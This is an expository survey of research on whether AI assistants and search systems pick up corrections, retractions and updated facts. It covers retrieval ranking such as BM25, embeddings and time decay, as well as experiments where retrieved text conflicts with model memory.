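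Leading questions seem likely to make an assistant do worse, but these tests provide little direct evidence of that. NPR's three-quarters average combines leading and non-leading questions. When NPR asked the leading question "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?", about a historic site that Russia had shelled, all six chatbots rejected the premise.

There is better evidence that assistants cite unreliable sites when corrections are scarce. Researchers call a topic with little reliable coverage a "data void". In the test by Alyukov and colleagues, 34 answers cited Pravda sites. Of these, 14 came from NewsGuard's highly specific prompts and 20 from prompts that the team had modelled on obscure details in Pravda stories. The three prompts about widely debunked claims produced none. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that a lack of good sources explains these citations better than deliberate manipulation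 of the models. It's hard to be sure, because the narrow prompts also closely resembled the Pravda stories, which would help a retriever find those stories even if a correction existed.

The audit of 63 fabrications found a similar pattern. Models rejected 93% of the stories that a certified fact-checking organisation had debunked, and 76% of the others. The overall rejection rate was 81%, which implies that fact-checkers covered only about 18 of the 63 stories. They may have picked the most prominent ones, which other outlets were likely to debunk as well, so the 17-point gap can't be attributed entirely to the fact-checks. Still, the models tended to reuse the specific vocabulary of corrections published before their training ended. This suggests that fact-checks can reach users in two ways, through search within days and through parametric memory once a company trains a new model.

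### Supplying the fact-check directly

If models miss corrections mainly because they don't find them, giving them the correction should help a great deal. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with claims that the US fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated between 2007 and 2024. The models had to predict which of PolitiFact's six labels, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", each claim had received, or answer that they didn't have enough information.

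The team scored the models by macro F1. For each label, precision $P$ is the share of the model's uses of that label that match PolitiFact's, and recall $R$ is the share of PolitiFact's uses that the model finds. These combine into

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

and macro F1 is the average over the six labels. A perfect score is 1. This is a demanding measure, because it penalises a model for labelling a "Pants on Fire" claim merely "False".

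Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that standard models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3 when fact-checking claims from memory. Models trained to reason at length before answering scored 0.06 higher on average. The researchers then built a database of 24,451 summaries of PolitiFact articles and gave each model the three, six or nine closest to the claim. With nine summaries, GPT-4o scored 0.90, compared with 0.27 from memory.

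The effect of open web search varied widely between companies. Search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50, to about 0.77, and this gain was roughly four-fifths of the gain from nine curated summaries. Gemini models did worse with search than without it and almost never cited a page. Curated evidence therefore beat web search for the models tested, but much of the difference comes from Gemini's weak search in early 2025. GPT-4o's search version linked to the exact PolitiFact article in 46% of its answers. It may have read the article other times without citing it, but the correction evidently didn't always reach its answers, even though it was on a well-known public website.

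The curated test was also easier than it sounds, because every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict and the right summary was among the top six for 98% of claims. A model could score well by finding the matching summary and copying its label. The result is therefore good evidence that models will usually adopt a clearly labelled correction when it is in the context, at least when no other page there supports the original claim, but weak evidence that they can judge a claim without being given the verdict. Controlled tests with conflicting pages are harder. A fact-check database also cannot help in the first hours of a false story, before anyone has written the fact-check.

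### Stale answers about the news

The false claims in these tests were mostly false from the start, but assistants also have trouble with updates, where the old statement used to be true. The European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), produced with the BBC, reports many examples. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed 2,709 answers given by the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025, and found significant accuracy problems in 20% of them. Outdated information was among the most common problems, but the 20% also includes other errors, such as altered quotations.

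The clearest case is the question "Who is the Pope?" Pope Francis died on 21 April 2025 and Leo XIV succeeded him. In late May, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each still named Francis when asked by at least one broadcaster. Copilot had retrieved the news of his death and included the date in its answer, but still named him as pope. ChatGPT also named Olaf Scholz as German chancellor and Jens Stoltenberg as head of NATO after both had left office.

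Some outdated answers came from old sources. Copilot told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006. In other cases, the assistant misused a current source. Gemini described Donald Trump's re-election as a future possibility while citing a White House page with the correct information. Fetching newer pages would fix the vaccine answer but not the one about Trump. The test may also have made retrieval harder, because each question included an instruction to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible.

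Fast-moving stories were especially difficult for assistants. When asked how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake, they gave answers with significant problems 47% of the time, even excluding sourcing problems. Early death tolls are often accurate reports of what officials knew that day, so nobody publishes a correction when the number rises, and an assistant has to use the articles' dates to tell which toll is current. The Finnish broadcaster Yle observed that assistants often combined articles from different times into one misleading account.

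Gemini also rejected a true premise. Two astronauts had just spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days. When Yle and the Portuguese broadcaster RTP asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini replied that they hadn't been and suggested that the user might be thinking of science fiction.

These products have changed since 2025, but the problem remains. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots 22 questions every day for ten weeks. None repeated the central misinformation behind the sensitive civic questions, but some presented outdated information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure. Assistants may handle a well-known falsehood better than a benefit rate that changed last month, because fact-checkers write about the falsehood at length and nobody debunks the old rate.

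None of these studies tested correction notices from news outlets or articles that a publisher edited without telling readers. Silent edits may be particularly hard for assistants to handle because the corrected page can keep its address, headline and date while other sites still carry the original wording. An assistant that found both versions would have no notice explaining the difference and perhaps no later date showing which is newer. To test this, researchers would need to save the article before and after the edit, then ask questions whose answers depend on the changed sentence.

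### When models' articles become new sources

People use assistants to write for the web as well as to read it, so an article that mentions a false claim can become a source for the next article. Liu (2026), in *When Generated Information Returns*, simulated this process with 12 facts, each paired with a false version. For example, a NASA briefing took place in Washington, but the false version placed it in Houston.

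Liu separates three things that an article can do with a false claim. **Presence** means that the complete claim appears, including its essential details. **Endorsement** means that the article adopts the claim as true, and **rejection** means that it explicitly dismisses the claim. An article can contain a claim without endorsing or rejecting it, as in "some posts place the briefing in Houston". Liu's main measure is the presence of a claim that the article doesn't reject:

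$$U = P(1-R),$$

where $P$ and $R$ are 1 if the article contains or rejects the claim, and 0 otherwise.

Four models each wrote short articles for a general audience over five rounds, with two writers per round. Every writer received 12 items: six supporting the false version, two supporting the true one, two of shared background, and two that differed between the groups from the third round on. For those last two, one group received the previous round's articles and the other received more outside material of the same length. The models got no instruction to check facts.

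| What the article did | With outside material (of 96 articles) | With recirculated articles (of 96 articles) |
|---|---|---|
| Contained the complete false claim | 85 | 92 |
| Contained it without rejecting it | 70 | 74 |
| Endorsed it | 22 | 14 |
| Explicitly rejected it | 15 | 18 |
| Adopted the correct account | 25 | 22 |

Recirculation raised the presence of complete false claims by 7.29 percentage points but lowered endorsement by 8.33 points. Over the rounds, writers tended to turn assertions into reports of other people's claims. Such an article sounds more careful, but it still contains every detail the next writer needs to repeat the error. Real chatbots produce similar text. Alyukov and colleagues found chatbot answers that linked to Pravda sites without supporting the false claim, and a third of these answers presented the sites as part of a set of "conflicting reports".

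The increase is small, though, at seven articles out of 96, and Kimi K2.6 wrote six of the seven. A second model that marked the same articles found a rise from 79 to 84 and a drop in endorsement from 19 to 9, so the direction of the change doesn't depend on a single marker. The starting point was high because the simulation had three false items for every true one and nothing to identify the true ones, so it would be surprising if most articles had left the false claim out. The simulation also never introduces a correction, so it measures how an unresolved falsehood spreads, not whether a fact-check could stop it.

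Liu then tried removing the false details from the recirculated articles. One edit changed "place the event in Houston" to "place it in one location" and left the rest of the text unchanged. The edits made almost no difference. Of 48 new articles, 35 contained the false claim without rejecting it when the edits were not used, and 36 did when they were. In a repeat, the count was 36 both with and without the edits. Given the edited text, one model still wrote that most community posts placed the event in Houston.

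It could do so because the six outside items still named Houston. The edits also covered only 28 of the 60 articles in the full experiment, which included three extra facts. The result is therefore weak evidence about cases where the recirculated article is the only source of the error. In one of the extra cases, a false quotation, removing the detail stopped one model in both runs from repeating it. A second model stopped in the first run but repeated the quotation in the second.

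## Do search systems rank the correction above the original?

When DeVerna and colleagues put PolitiFact's verdict into the context, models usually adopted it. In everyday use, a correction first has to rank among the top few search results. Most ranking methods measure how well a document matches the question, not whether its claims still hold.

### Matching words

The standard formula for keyword search is BM25, which dates from the 1990s. It scores a document $d$ for a query $q$ by adding up a contribution from each query word $t$:

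$$\text{BM25}(q,d)=\sum_{t\in q}\text{IDF}(t)\cdot\frac{f(t,d)\,(k_1+1)}{f(t,d)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|d|}{L}\right)}$$

Here $f(t,d)$ is the number of times the word occurs in the document, $|d|$ is the document's length and $L$ is the average length. $\text{IDF}(t)$ is a weight that is larger for rarer words, commonly $\ln\left(1+\frac{N-n+0.5}{n+0.5}\right)$, where $n$ of the $N$ documents contain the word. The constant $k_1$ controls how quickly each repetition adds less to the score, and $b$ controls the penalty for long documents. With the common settings $k_1=1.5$ and $b=0.75$, a word that occurs once in a document of average length contributes exactly its IDF. Ten occurrences contribute 2.17 times as much, and the contribution stays below 2.5 times the IDF however often the word is repeated.

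The BM25 formula doesn't account for whether a text is true or when it was written. Suppose a shop changes its returns policy from 30 days to 60 (an example adapted from Xu, 2026, *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*). A customer asks, "How many days do I have to return a purchase?" The two versions differ only in a number that isn't in the question, so BM25 gives them identical scores and their order is arbitrary. If the customer asks, "Do I still have 30 days to return a purchase?", the old version ranks first because it also matches "30".

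### Matching meanings

Embedding search compares the long lists of numbers described earlier, called vectors, usually by their directions:

$$\cos(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

A similarity of 1 means the vectors point the same way. Matching by meaning doesn't help much with the amended policy because, according to Xu, both versions would have nearly the same similarity to the question. Xu didn't measure this, but it's plausible for two texts that differ by one number. On a small artificial benchmark of versioned policies, ordinary embedding search ranked the right passage first for only 31.0% of the test questions. *TEMPS* (2026) attributes the weakness to training, which doesn't teach the language models that produce these vectors to distinguish between times.

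Better matching can't fully solve the problem, because both methods compare the question with one document at a time. The old page usually doesn't mention that a newer policy has replaced it, so comparing the question with that page alone won't reveal that it's out of date.

Retracted papers are a partial exception. According to *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (2026), they typically stay on the publisher's website with a changed title, a notice and extra markings such as a watermark. A search that finds the marked paper therefore finds the warning too, so it matters less whether the paper ranks above the separate retraction notice. But the warning reaches the model only if the search system has re-indexed the page since the retraction and the passage it gives the model includes the title or notice.

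### Notices that don't resemble the question

A separate retraction notice is less likely to rank above the original paper. If a question has four informative words, each with an IDF of 1 for simplicity, a paper of average length that uses each word ten times scores 4 × 2.17, or about 8.7. In a notice a tenth as long, a single mention of a word scores 1.68 instead of 1, because the formula favors shorter documents. A notice that contains only the two question words in the paper's title, once each, scores 3.4, and one that contains all four scores 6.7.

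In *Controlling Authority Retrieval*, Bacellar (2026) tested this kind of mismatch on three sets of real documents, each pairing an original with a later document that Bacellar treats as superseding it. The embedding results below are for MiniLM, a small, widely used model.

| Later document | What the question contained | BM25: later document in top five | Embeddings: later document in top five |
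|---|---|---|---|
| Release note with a security fix (159 pairs) | A description of the flaw | 13.8% | 27.0% |
| The same release notes | The product's name and the flaw's ID | 64.1% | 13.2% |
| Supreme Court opinion overruling an earlier case (122 pairs) | The earlier case's name | 89.3% | 17.2% |
| Drug recall notice (500 pairs) | The condition the drug treats | 0.4% | 6.4% |

The security fixes are updates, because the software was vulnerable until someone repaired it. When the question described the flaw, BM25 put the original warning in the top five 97.5% of the time and the fix 13.8% of the time. Release notes tend to use phrases like "fixed in version 4.17.12" instead of describing the problem. In Bacellar's opening example, someone asks whether a flaw in the JavaScript library lodash is still unpatched, and the note announcing the fix ranks 420th out of about 2,300 documents by embedding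 similarity.

Court opinions name the case they overrule, so BM25, a keyword search method, can match on that name. Retraction notices normally name the retracted paper too, so a keyword search for its title should have a good chance of finding the notice. A question about the paper's topic may not find it. This is an inference from the court cases, since Bacellar didn't test retractions.

There are reasons for some caution about the exact percentages. A language model wrote the descriptions of the security flaws from the text of the original warnings, which makes those warnings easier to match. Bacellar also added 2,000 invented warnings to the collection but no invented fixes. The drug test is weaker still because its questions leave out the drug's name. Also, a recall of contaminated batches doesn't usually cancel a drug's approval, so the recall notice may not be the right answer to "Is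 the drug still approved?"

Larger embedding models didn't help with the security fixes. None of the seven models tested, which had 22 million to 335 million parameters, put the fix in the top five more than 28.3% of the time. In another method, a language model drafted an imaginary release note, and the system searched for documents resembling it. This method found the real note for 15.1% of questions.

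Reranking also performed poorly. Bacellar combined the top 20 results from BM25 with the top 20 from embedding search and had a reranker choose five. Those five included the fix for 23.3% of questions. Bacellar says the fix was usually missing from the candidates, but that can't fully explain the result, because embedding search alone had the fix in its top ten for 36.5% of questions. The reranker must have left out some of the available fixes.

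These misses led to wrong answers. With embedding search, GPT-4o-mini answered that a flaw was unpatched for 39% of the questions where a fix existed. Systems that follow links from an original to its replacement can do much better, but only if someone has recorded those links.

### Denials and negation

Many corrections simply deny the original claim, so it matters whether a retriever can distinguish "the supplement lowers blood pressure" from "the supplement does not lower blood pressure". In *NevIR*, Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme (2023) tested this with 2,556 pairs of passages that differed by little more than a negation. In one pair, the first passage says steel alloys replaced nickel in coins except in the United States and Canada, and the second says this happened throughout the Americas. Crowdworkers wrote one question for each passage. For this pair, they asked which countries replaced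 nickel and which did not.

A retriever got credit only if it ranked the right passage first for both questions, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Every embedding model scored below 12%. They did worse than chance because a model that ignores the negation ranks the same passage first both times, which always fails. The vectors for the two passages were almost identical. TF-IDF, a simpler relative of BM25, scored 2%, but the test was designed to make it score low by barring crowdworkers from using words in their questions that appeared in only one of the passages. The best result, 50.6%, came from a large reranker that processes the question and passage together. Three people each ranked ten sampled pairs and made no mistakes.

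van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing NevIR*, confirmed these results and added newer models. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large scored 22.6%, and the best embedding model, GritLM-7B, reached 39.0%. OpenAI's o3-mini, used as a reranker, scored 77.3%. These are models from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may well do better.

Training on negation raised one embedding model's score from 11.1% to about 50%, but made the model worse at ordinary search. In one case, it began to rank pages about other well-known people above pages about the person named in the query. For embedding models, the improvement also didn't carry over to a second test, in which the questions excluded something, as in a request for flowers other than tulips.

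This weakness hurts corrections less than the scores suggest. A retriever that ignores negation will rank a claim and its denial about equally, so both have a good chance of reaching a reranker, which is better at telling them apart. Weller and colleagues note that such retrievers may be good enough for a rough first search. A fact-check that repeats the false claim to deny it should therefore be fairly easy to find, but an administrative notice that never repeats the claim is more likely to be missed.

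### Links and citations

Web search engines also use signals from outside the text, such as how many other pages link to a page. This may favour originals, which have had longer to collect links than their corrections. Papers can also keep gaining citations after they are retracted, as Gracia's count shows. An academic search tool that uses citations to rank results would count these in the retracted paper's favour, while the retraction notice might have none.

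Search engines could also favor the correction, since a famous correction attracts links of its own and a search engine can give extra weight to trusted fact-checking sites. Citation counts don't measure search position, so they can't show how much popularity helps originals in web search. A direct test would compare the rankings of originals and corrections that match a query equally well but have different numbers of links.

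### Weighting by date

A more deliberate remedy is to lower a document's score as it ages. Wei, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Decayed Vector Search in the Rhythm of TANGO*, study a common form of this:

$$\text{score}=s\times 2^{-\text{age}/h}$$

Here $s$ is the similarity and $h$ is the half-life, the time it takes for a document's score to halve. Suppose a retracted paper is 24 months old and has a similarity of 0.86, while its notice is 2 months old and has a similarity of 0.71. With a half-life of 12 months, the notice wins easily:

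$$0.86\times 2^{-24/12}\approx 0.22 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.71\times 2^{-2/12}\approx 0.63$$

With a half-life of 120 months, the paper wins:

$$0.86\times 2^{-24/120}\approx 0.75 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.71\times 2^{-2/120}\approx 0.70$$

The two scores are equal at a half-life of about 80 months. A short half-life can rank a sound ten-year-old paper too low, even though its similarity in this example is 0.95.

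| Scoring method | Retracted paper | Notice | Sound ten-year-old paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity only | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| Multiplied, half-life 120 months | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| Multiplied, half-life 12 months | 0.22 | 0.63 | 0.001 |
| Added (70% similarity, 30% freshness), half-life 12 months | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.67 |

The 12-month setting that raises the notice's rank also divides the sound paper's score by 1,024, so a page published today with a similarity of only 0.01 would outrank that paper.

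The last row uses an alternative that Wei and colleagues also study, $\alpha s+(1-\alpha)\,2^{-\text{age}/h}$, with $\alpha=0.7$. Because this formula adds freshness instead of multiplying by it, old documents can still rank well, but here the retracted paper still scores slightly higher than the sound one. Real systems can use half-lives far shorter than 12 months. Wei and colleagues report that OpenClaw, an AI agent, uses 30 days.

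Time weighting also does little for quick corrections, and suits updates and slow retractions much better. With the multiplied score, a later document is favored over an earlier one by a factor of $2^{g/h}$, where $g$ is the gap between their dates and $h$ is the half-life. The notice in the example needs a factor of 1.21 (0.86/0.71), and a 22-month gap with a 12-month half-life gives it 3.56. With the same half-life, a fact-check published three days after a false claim would get less than 1.01. Even a 14-day half-life would give it only 1.16. This factor doesn't grow over time, because both documents age at the same rate.

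In *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG*, Grofsky (2025) added a freshness score to the similarity score when ranking 4,500 descriptions of software vulnerabilities. The test used five queries, such as "latest SQL injection vulnerabilities", and checked whether the newest relevant entry for each appeared in the top ten. With similarity alone, none did. With a 14-day half-life, two appeared when freshness had 30% of the weight, and three when it had 70%. The share of top-ten results that were on topic fell from 84% with similarity alone to 76% at the lower freshness weight and 68% at the higher one.

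The test used only five queries, the best setting was picked on those same queries, and none of them involved a document that corrected another. Date weighting raised the newest SQL injection entry from 50th place to third, but it raised the newest privilege escalation entry only from 2,173rd to 104th. Sorting just the 50 most similar entries by date found the newest entry for one of the five queries, because the newest entries for the other four weren't among those 50. A system that considers dates only when reranking may therefore already have excluded the newer document.

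Other systems use dates more selectively. *TimelyRAG* (2026) compares the times mentioned in the question with those of each document, and it improved both BM25 and embedding retrieval. *Re3* (2025) learns how much weight to give time for each query, which makes sense because a document's date matters more for "Who is the pope?" than for "When did Rome fall?" Sorting by date alone is riskier because it can make the results less relevant, as *When Old Facts Return* (2026) notes. Rerankers built on language models can also favor some dates over others, even if nobody adds a formula for it.

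### A large test with old and new Wikipedia pages

Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) measured both the ranking and its effect on answers in *HoH*. They compared monthly snapshots of Wikipedia from June to November 2024 to find sentences whose facts had changed. A small language model, trained on about 2,000 labelled sentence pairs, filtered out changes that affected only the wording. Llama 3.1 70B then wrote a question for each remaining change, along with the current and outdated answers. For example, "Who is the current Master of the Horse?" has the outdated answer Lord de Mauley and the current answer Lord Ashton of Hyde. The full set contains 96,124 questions and 219,463 documents, and the tests used 10,000 of the questions.

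The search engine used BM25, with or without a penalty for older documents. The table gives the share of questions for which a current or outdated document appeared in the results.

| | Current, top 5 | Outdated, top 5 | Current, top 50 | Outdated, top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without time weighting | 87.1% | 88.4% | 95.5% | 97.5% |
| With time weighting | 70.2% | 49.5% | 82.9% | 64.6% |

Without time weighting, the two versions nearly tie, as expected from the returns policy. The current version was in the top five for 87.1% of questions and the outdated one for 88.4%, so both were there for at least 75%. Time weighting removed many outdated documents, but it also raised the share of questions with no current document in the top five from 13% to 30%. Newer pages on other subjects probably displaced some of the current ones. Ouyang and colleagues don't report how steep the penalty for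 age was, and a milder one might have removed outdated documents while losing fewer current ones.

Stronger filters excluded more outdated passages but also missed more current ones. In a separate comparison of individual passages, ordinary embedding retrieval found a current passage for 73.1% of questions and an outdated one for 55.1%. MRAG, a published time-aware method, found a current passage for 31.8% and an outdated one for 5.7%. TempRALM, another such method, found a current passage for 47.3% and an outdated one for 24.0%.

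All of these questions concern updates. The outdated pages are also earlier versions of the current articles, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the two unusually similar. A correction written by someone else would share less wording with the original, so its search score might not come close to the original's.

In the second half of the study, Ouyang and colleagues gave models the passages directly, each with its last-modified date. They told the models the current date, asked for the most up-to-date information and allowed the answer "Unsure". A correct answer earned 1 point, "Unsure" 0 and a wrong answer −1, so each score below is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. GPT-4o answered only 1,000 of the questions.

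| Model | Current passage plus six on similar topics | Current and outdated passages, newest first | Current and outdated passages, oldest first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.0 | 83.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.9 | 55.6 | 44.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 70.2 | 7.8 | 61.5 |
| GPT-4o | 88.0 | 58.0 | 71.4 |

One outdated passage hurt performance more than six passages on similar topics. Order also mattered a great deal. Both Llama models did better with the current passage first, while Qwen and GPT-4o did better with it last, so no single way of sorting the results would have suited all four. Qwen's score of 7.8 comes from 42% right answers and 34% wrong ones. A model that reliably followed the dates would have scored about the same in either order, so position evidently influenced these models despite the instructions.

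Finding only the outdated page led to more wrong answers than finding nothing. With no documents, Llama 3.1 70B answered "Unsure" 62% of the time and was wrong 29% of the time. With an outdated passage and one on a similar topic, it was wrong 83% of the time. When Ouyang and colleagues ran the whole process, from time-weighted search to answer, Llama 3.1 70B scored 51.7, Llama 3.1 8B scored 40.0 and Qwen scored 29.9.

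These models date from 2024. Current models are far more capable and may handle dated passages much better, so the scores are best treated as historical. The findings about search are less outdated, because BM25 still works the same way and a better model can't use a current page that the search didn't return.

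## Does a retrieved page override what the model already remembers?

A model trained in 2025 will have learned that Argentina are the men's football world champions. Spain beat them in the 2026 final, as Fouilhé, Asher and Muller note in *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), so a page about that match contradicts the model's parametric memory. If the search returns the page, the model has to answer from either its memory or the page. It can go wrong by keeping an outdated answer or by replacing a correct one with an error from the page.

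Only the first of these mistakes makes a model miss a correction. But most experiments plant a false value in a page, because that's much easier than finding errors a model has memorised. The results show how strongly a page can override a model's memory, but following the page is usually a mistake in these tests, while a model should follow a page that contains a real correction.

### Early tests with swapped names and invented passages

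The first systematic tests made models look stubborn. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took questions that a model could answer correctly from a passage and replaced the answer in the passage with another name. In one case the new passage stated that the United States declared war on Taiwan in April 1917. When asked whom the US fought in the First World War, the model still answered "Germany". Longpre and colleagues measured this with a memorization ratio,

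$$M_R=\frac{p_o}{p_o+p_s},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of answers that gave the original name and $p_s$ the share that gave the substitute. For T5, an early language model that they had trained to answer questions from passages, the ratio was 29.5% on questions from its training set. On new questions whose answers never appeared in that set, it was only 1.5%. The ratio also grew with the size of the model, from under 15% to at least 50% on familiar questions.

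Training was part of the cause. Models trained with less relevant passages ignored the passage more often. Adding training questions with swapped names cut the ratio from 29.5% to 2.6%. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports a ratio below 3.6% on the same set of questions for a model trained to read many passages at once.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that the swapped passages were unconvincing. For example, replacing "Washington D.C." with "London" in a sentence that also mentions the Washington Monument leaves a clue to the old answer. They therefore asked each model for its answer and some supporting background, then had ChatGPT write a fluent passage supporting a different answer. They discarded cases where a passage didn't clearly support its answer, or where the model changed its answer after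 reading its own background text.

When given only the invented passages, ChatGPT kept its original answer in 3.7% of cases and GPT-4 in 8.9%, excluding "uncertain" answers, on questions about people, films and similar subjects. Both models had mostly kept their original answers when the passages had swapped names, so the quality of the writing seems to explain much of the difference. The models kept their original answers far more often when one of two passages agreed with their memory, but in that case the documents also conflicted with each other.

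A few of these passages corrected a model's mistake. One model named Martin Ransohoff as the producer of the film *The Cardinal*, and the passage written to contradict it correctly named Otto Preminger. The main results combine these passages with false ones, so they don't show whether models accept true corrections more readily than false ones.

### How confidence and plausibility affect the choice

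In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested both mistakes using 1,294 questions on drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, each with a document containing the answer. They changed the answer in the document by varying amounts and compared each model's replies with and without the document.

| Model | Followed the document when only the model's memory was right | Kept its memory when only the document was right |
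|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3 | 52.9% | 4.1% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 4.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 5.7% |

The last column is the most relevant to corrections. When a model remembered something wrong and the document was right, it repeated its remembered answer only 4 to 7% of the time. It followed the document in 79 to 90% of cases and otherwise gave a third answer. These models date from 2024 or earlier, but they were already much more likely to follow a wrong document than to ignore a right one.

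Models followed the document less often when its value was further from the answer they remembered. For example, GPT-4o answered from memory that the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation is 20 mg. It gave the correct answer, 30 mg, after reading the unaltered document. It also answered 45 mg when an altered document gave that false value, but it still answered 20 mg when the document gave 3, 12 or 300 mg.

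This tendency protects a model against absurd errors, but it could also make the model reject a large correction. If a journal misprinted a dose of 50 mg as 5 mg and a model memorised the misprint, the corrected figure would be ten times the memorised one. Wu and colleagues didn't test this case separately.

Models were also less likely to follow the document when they were more confident in the answer they remembered. Wu and colleagues measured confidence as the average probability the model assigned to the words in that answer. For every 10-point rise in this probability, the chance of following the document fell by between 1 and 4.5 points, depending on the subject. That could be a problem for corrections, because a model might confidently remember a false claim that many websites repeated.

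Wu and colleagues also tried choosing between the model's remembered answer and its document-based answer by keeping the more probable one, after adjusting for the fact that document-based answers nearly always get high probabilities. For GPT-4o, this cut the rate of following wrong documents by about two-thirds but quadrupled the rate of keeping a wrong memory. The overall score improved because following wrong documents was the more common mistake in this test. In a system that mostly retrieves reliable corrections, the same change could cause more errors than it prevents.

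### Newer models, instructions and earlier answers

Recent models still readily follow the context. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) put a false sentence, such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter", before each of 450 simple questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. Without the false sentence, they answered only 52% and 62% of the questions correctly, so they often had no correct memory to override.

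The models switched to the false answer less often when they had already answered from memory. Jeripity Venkata had them answer first, then told them in the next message that a new source disagreed. Claude switched 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%. GPT-5.5 switched for 94.6% of the facts about obscure subjects but only 71.0% of those about popular ones. An assistant that has already repeated a famous claim may therefore be somewhat harder to correct later in the same conversation, even if it would have accepted the correction at the start.

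Facts that change may be especially hard to override. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), the written version of a conference keynote, reports that context was least persuasive for facts that change over time or that people dispute. Whether a fact was changeable or disputed predicted resistance better than the fact's popularity did. This is a problem because these facts most often need updating. Jeripity Venkata instead found that popularity mattered and the number of edits to a subject's Wikidata entry had no effect, but most of those questions were about stable facts, such as who directed a film.

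Instructions can reverse the outcome. When Jeripity Venkata told five models to use only the document, all of them followed the document essentially every time. When told instead to use its own knowledge because the document might contain errors, Claude followed the document 7.6% of the time, GPT-5.5 6.1% and DeepSeek V3 70.8%. Fouilhé and colleagues found that merely rephrasing the question, for example by starting it with "Of course", could shift a model's reliance on memory by at least 80 percentage points.

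Telling a model to check a retrieved page can make it more likely to adopt a false answer. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) gave models true and false passages about 3,629 news questions. One prompt let the model use both the passage and its own knowledge to give the answer it believed correct. A second prompt, called Verify, told it to check the passage's reliability, then either answer from the passage or decline to answer. On events from before the models' training ended, Verify raised the rate at which o4-mini adopted false answers from 33.9% to 87.0%, apparently because the model could no longer answer from memory and its check usually missed the false passages.

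Verify also made all six models worse at using true passages, lowering their accuracy on events from after training by 2.5 to 19.5 points. For the earlier events, most of the lost correct answers became refusals. The passages reported new events rather than correcting something the model had memorised, so these results are only a rough guide to how Verify would affect corrections.

### Search results that the model never opens

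All of these experiments gave the model the text directly. An assistant with web search also has to choose whether to open a page or answer from the snippets in the search results. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, studied this choice with 225 facts that had changed after the models' training ended, including football transfers, company results, deaths and drug labels. Nearly all are plain updates, though the 62 revised drug labels and eight reclassified chemicals are a little closer to corrections, since regulators may have revised them after learning more about the same substance.

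First, they tested GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, with its own live web search. Luna searched in every one of 1,747 episodes but opened no page in 53.6% of them. In one episode dated 8 August 2026, they asked whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Enrique Lores had taken over the job on 1 March. Luna searched PayPal's website once, with Chriss's name in the query, and got 18 results. It opened none of them, answered yes and cited an outdated article on the site.

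This failure probably has more than one cause. The user's question contained the old name, Luna copied it into the query, and the query favoured pages that mentioned Chriss. The outdated article also matched whatever Luna remembered from before March. The example therefore doesn't show whether Luna would still have answered from memory if it had read a page naming Lores.

To compare models fairly, Walters and colleagues then gave every model the same ten search results for 223 of the facts, whatever query it wrote. The team always included a page with the current answer, inserting it if the search engine hadn't ranked it in the top ten. The models could open pages or answer straight away.

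| Model | Search episodes with no page opened | Accuracy on open questions |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.6% | 92.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 7.9% | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 9.9% | 91.8% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 13.4% | 94.4% |
| gemma-4-31b with reasoning | 56.5% | 89.6% |
| gemma-4-31b | 64.6% | 92.0% |
| qwen3-8b | 76.0% | 85.8% |

An open question here is one that doesn't contain the old answer, such as "Which club does Bernardo Silva play for?" Accuracy excludes replies in which the model declined to answer. Even the weakest model, qwen3-8b, was right 85.8% of the time, so it usually gave the updated answer. The two columns are also less closely related than one might expect. The version of gemma-4-31b without reasoning opened no page in nearly two-thirds of its episodes, but was about as accurate as gpt-oss-120b, which almost always opened one.

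Across all models and question types, 6.4% of answers based only on snippets were stale (87 of 1,366). When the model opened a page and cited it, 1.3% were stale (8 of 632). That rate is about four-fifths lower, but opening pages may not account for the whole difference, because Walters and colleagues let the models choose when to open a page instead of assigning reading depth at random. The least accurate model, qwen3-8b, also opened the fewest pages. Some questions may also be both harder to answer and less likely to lead a model to open a page.

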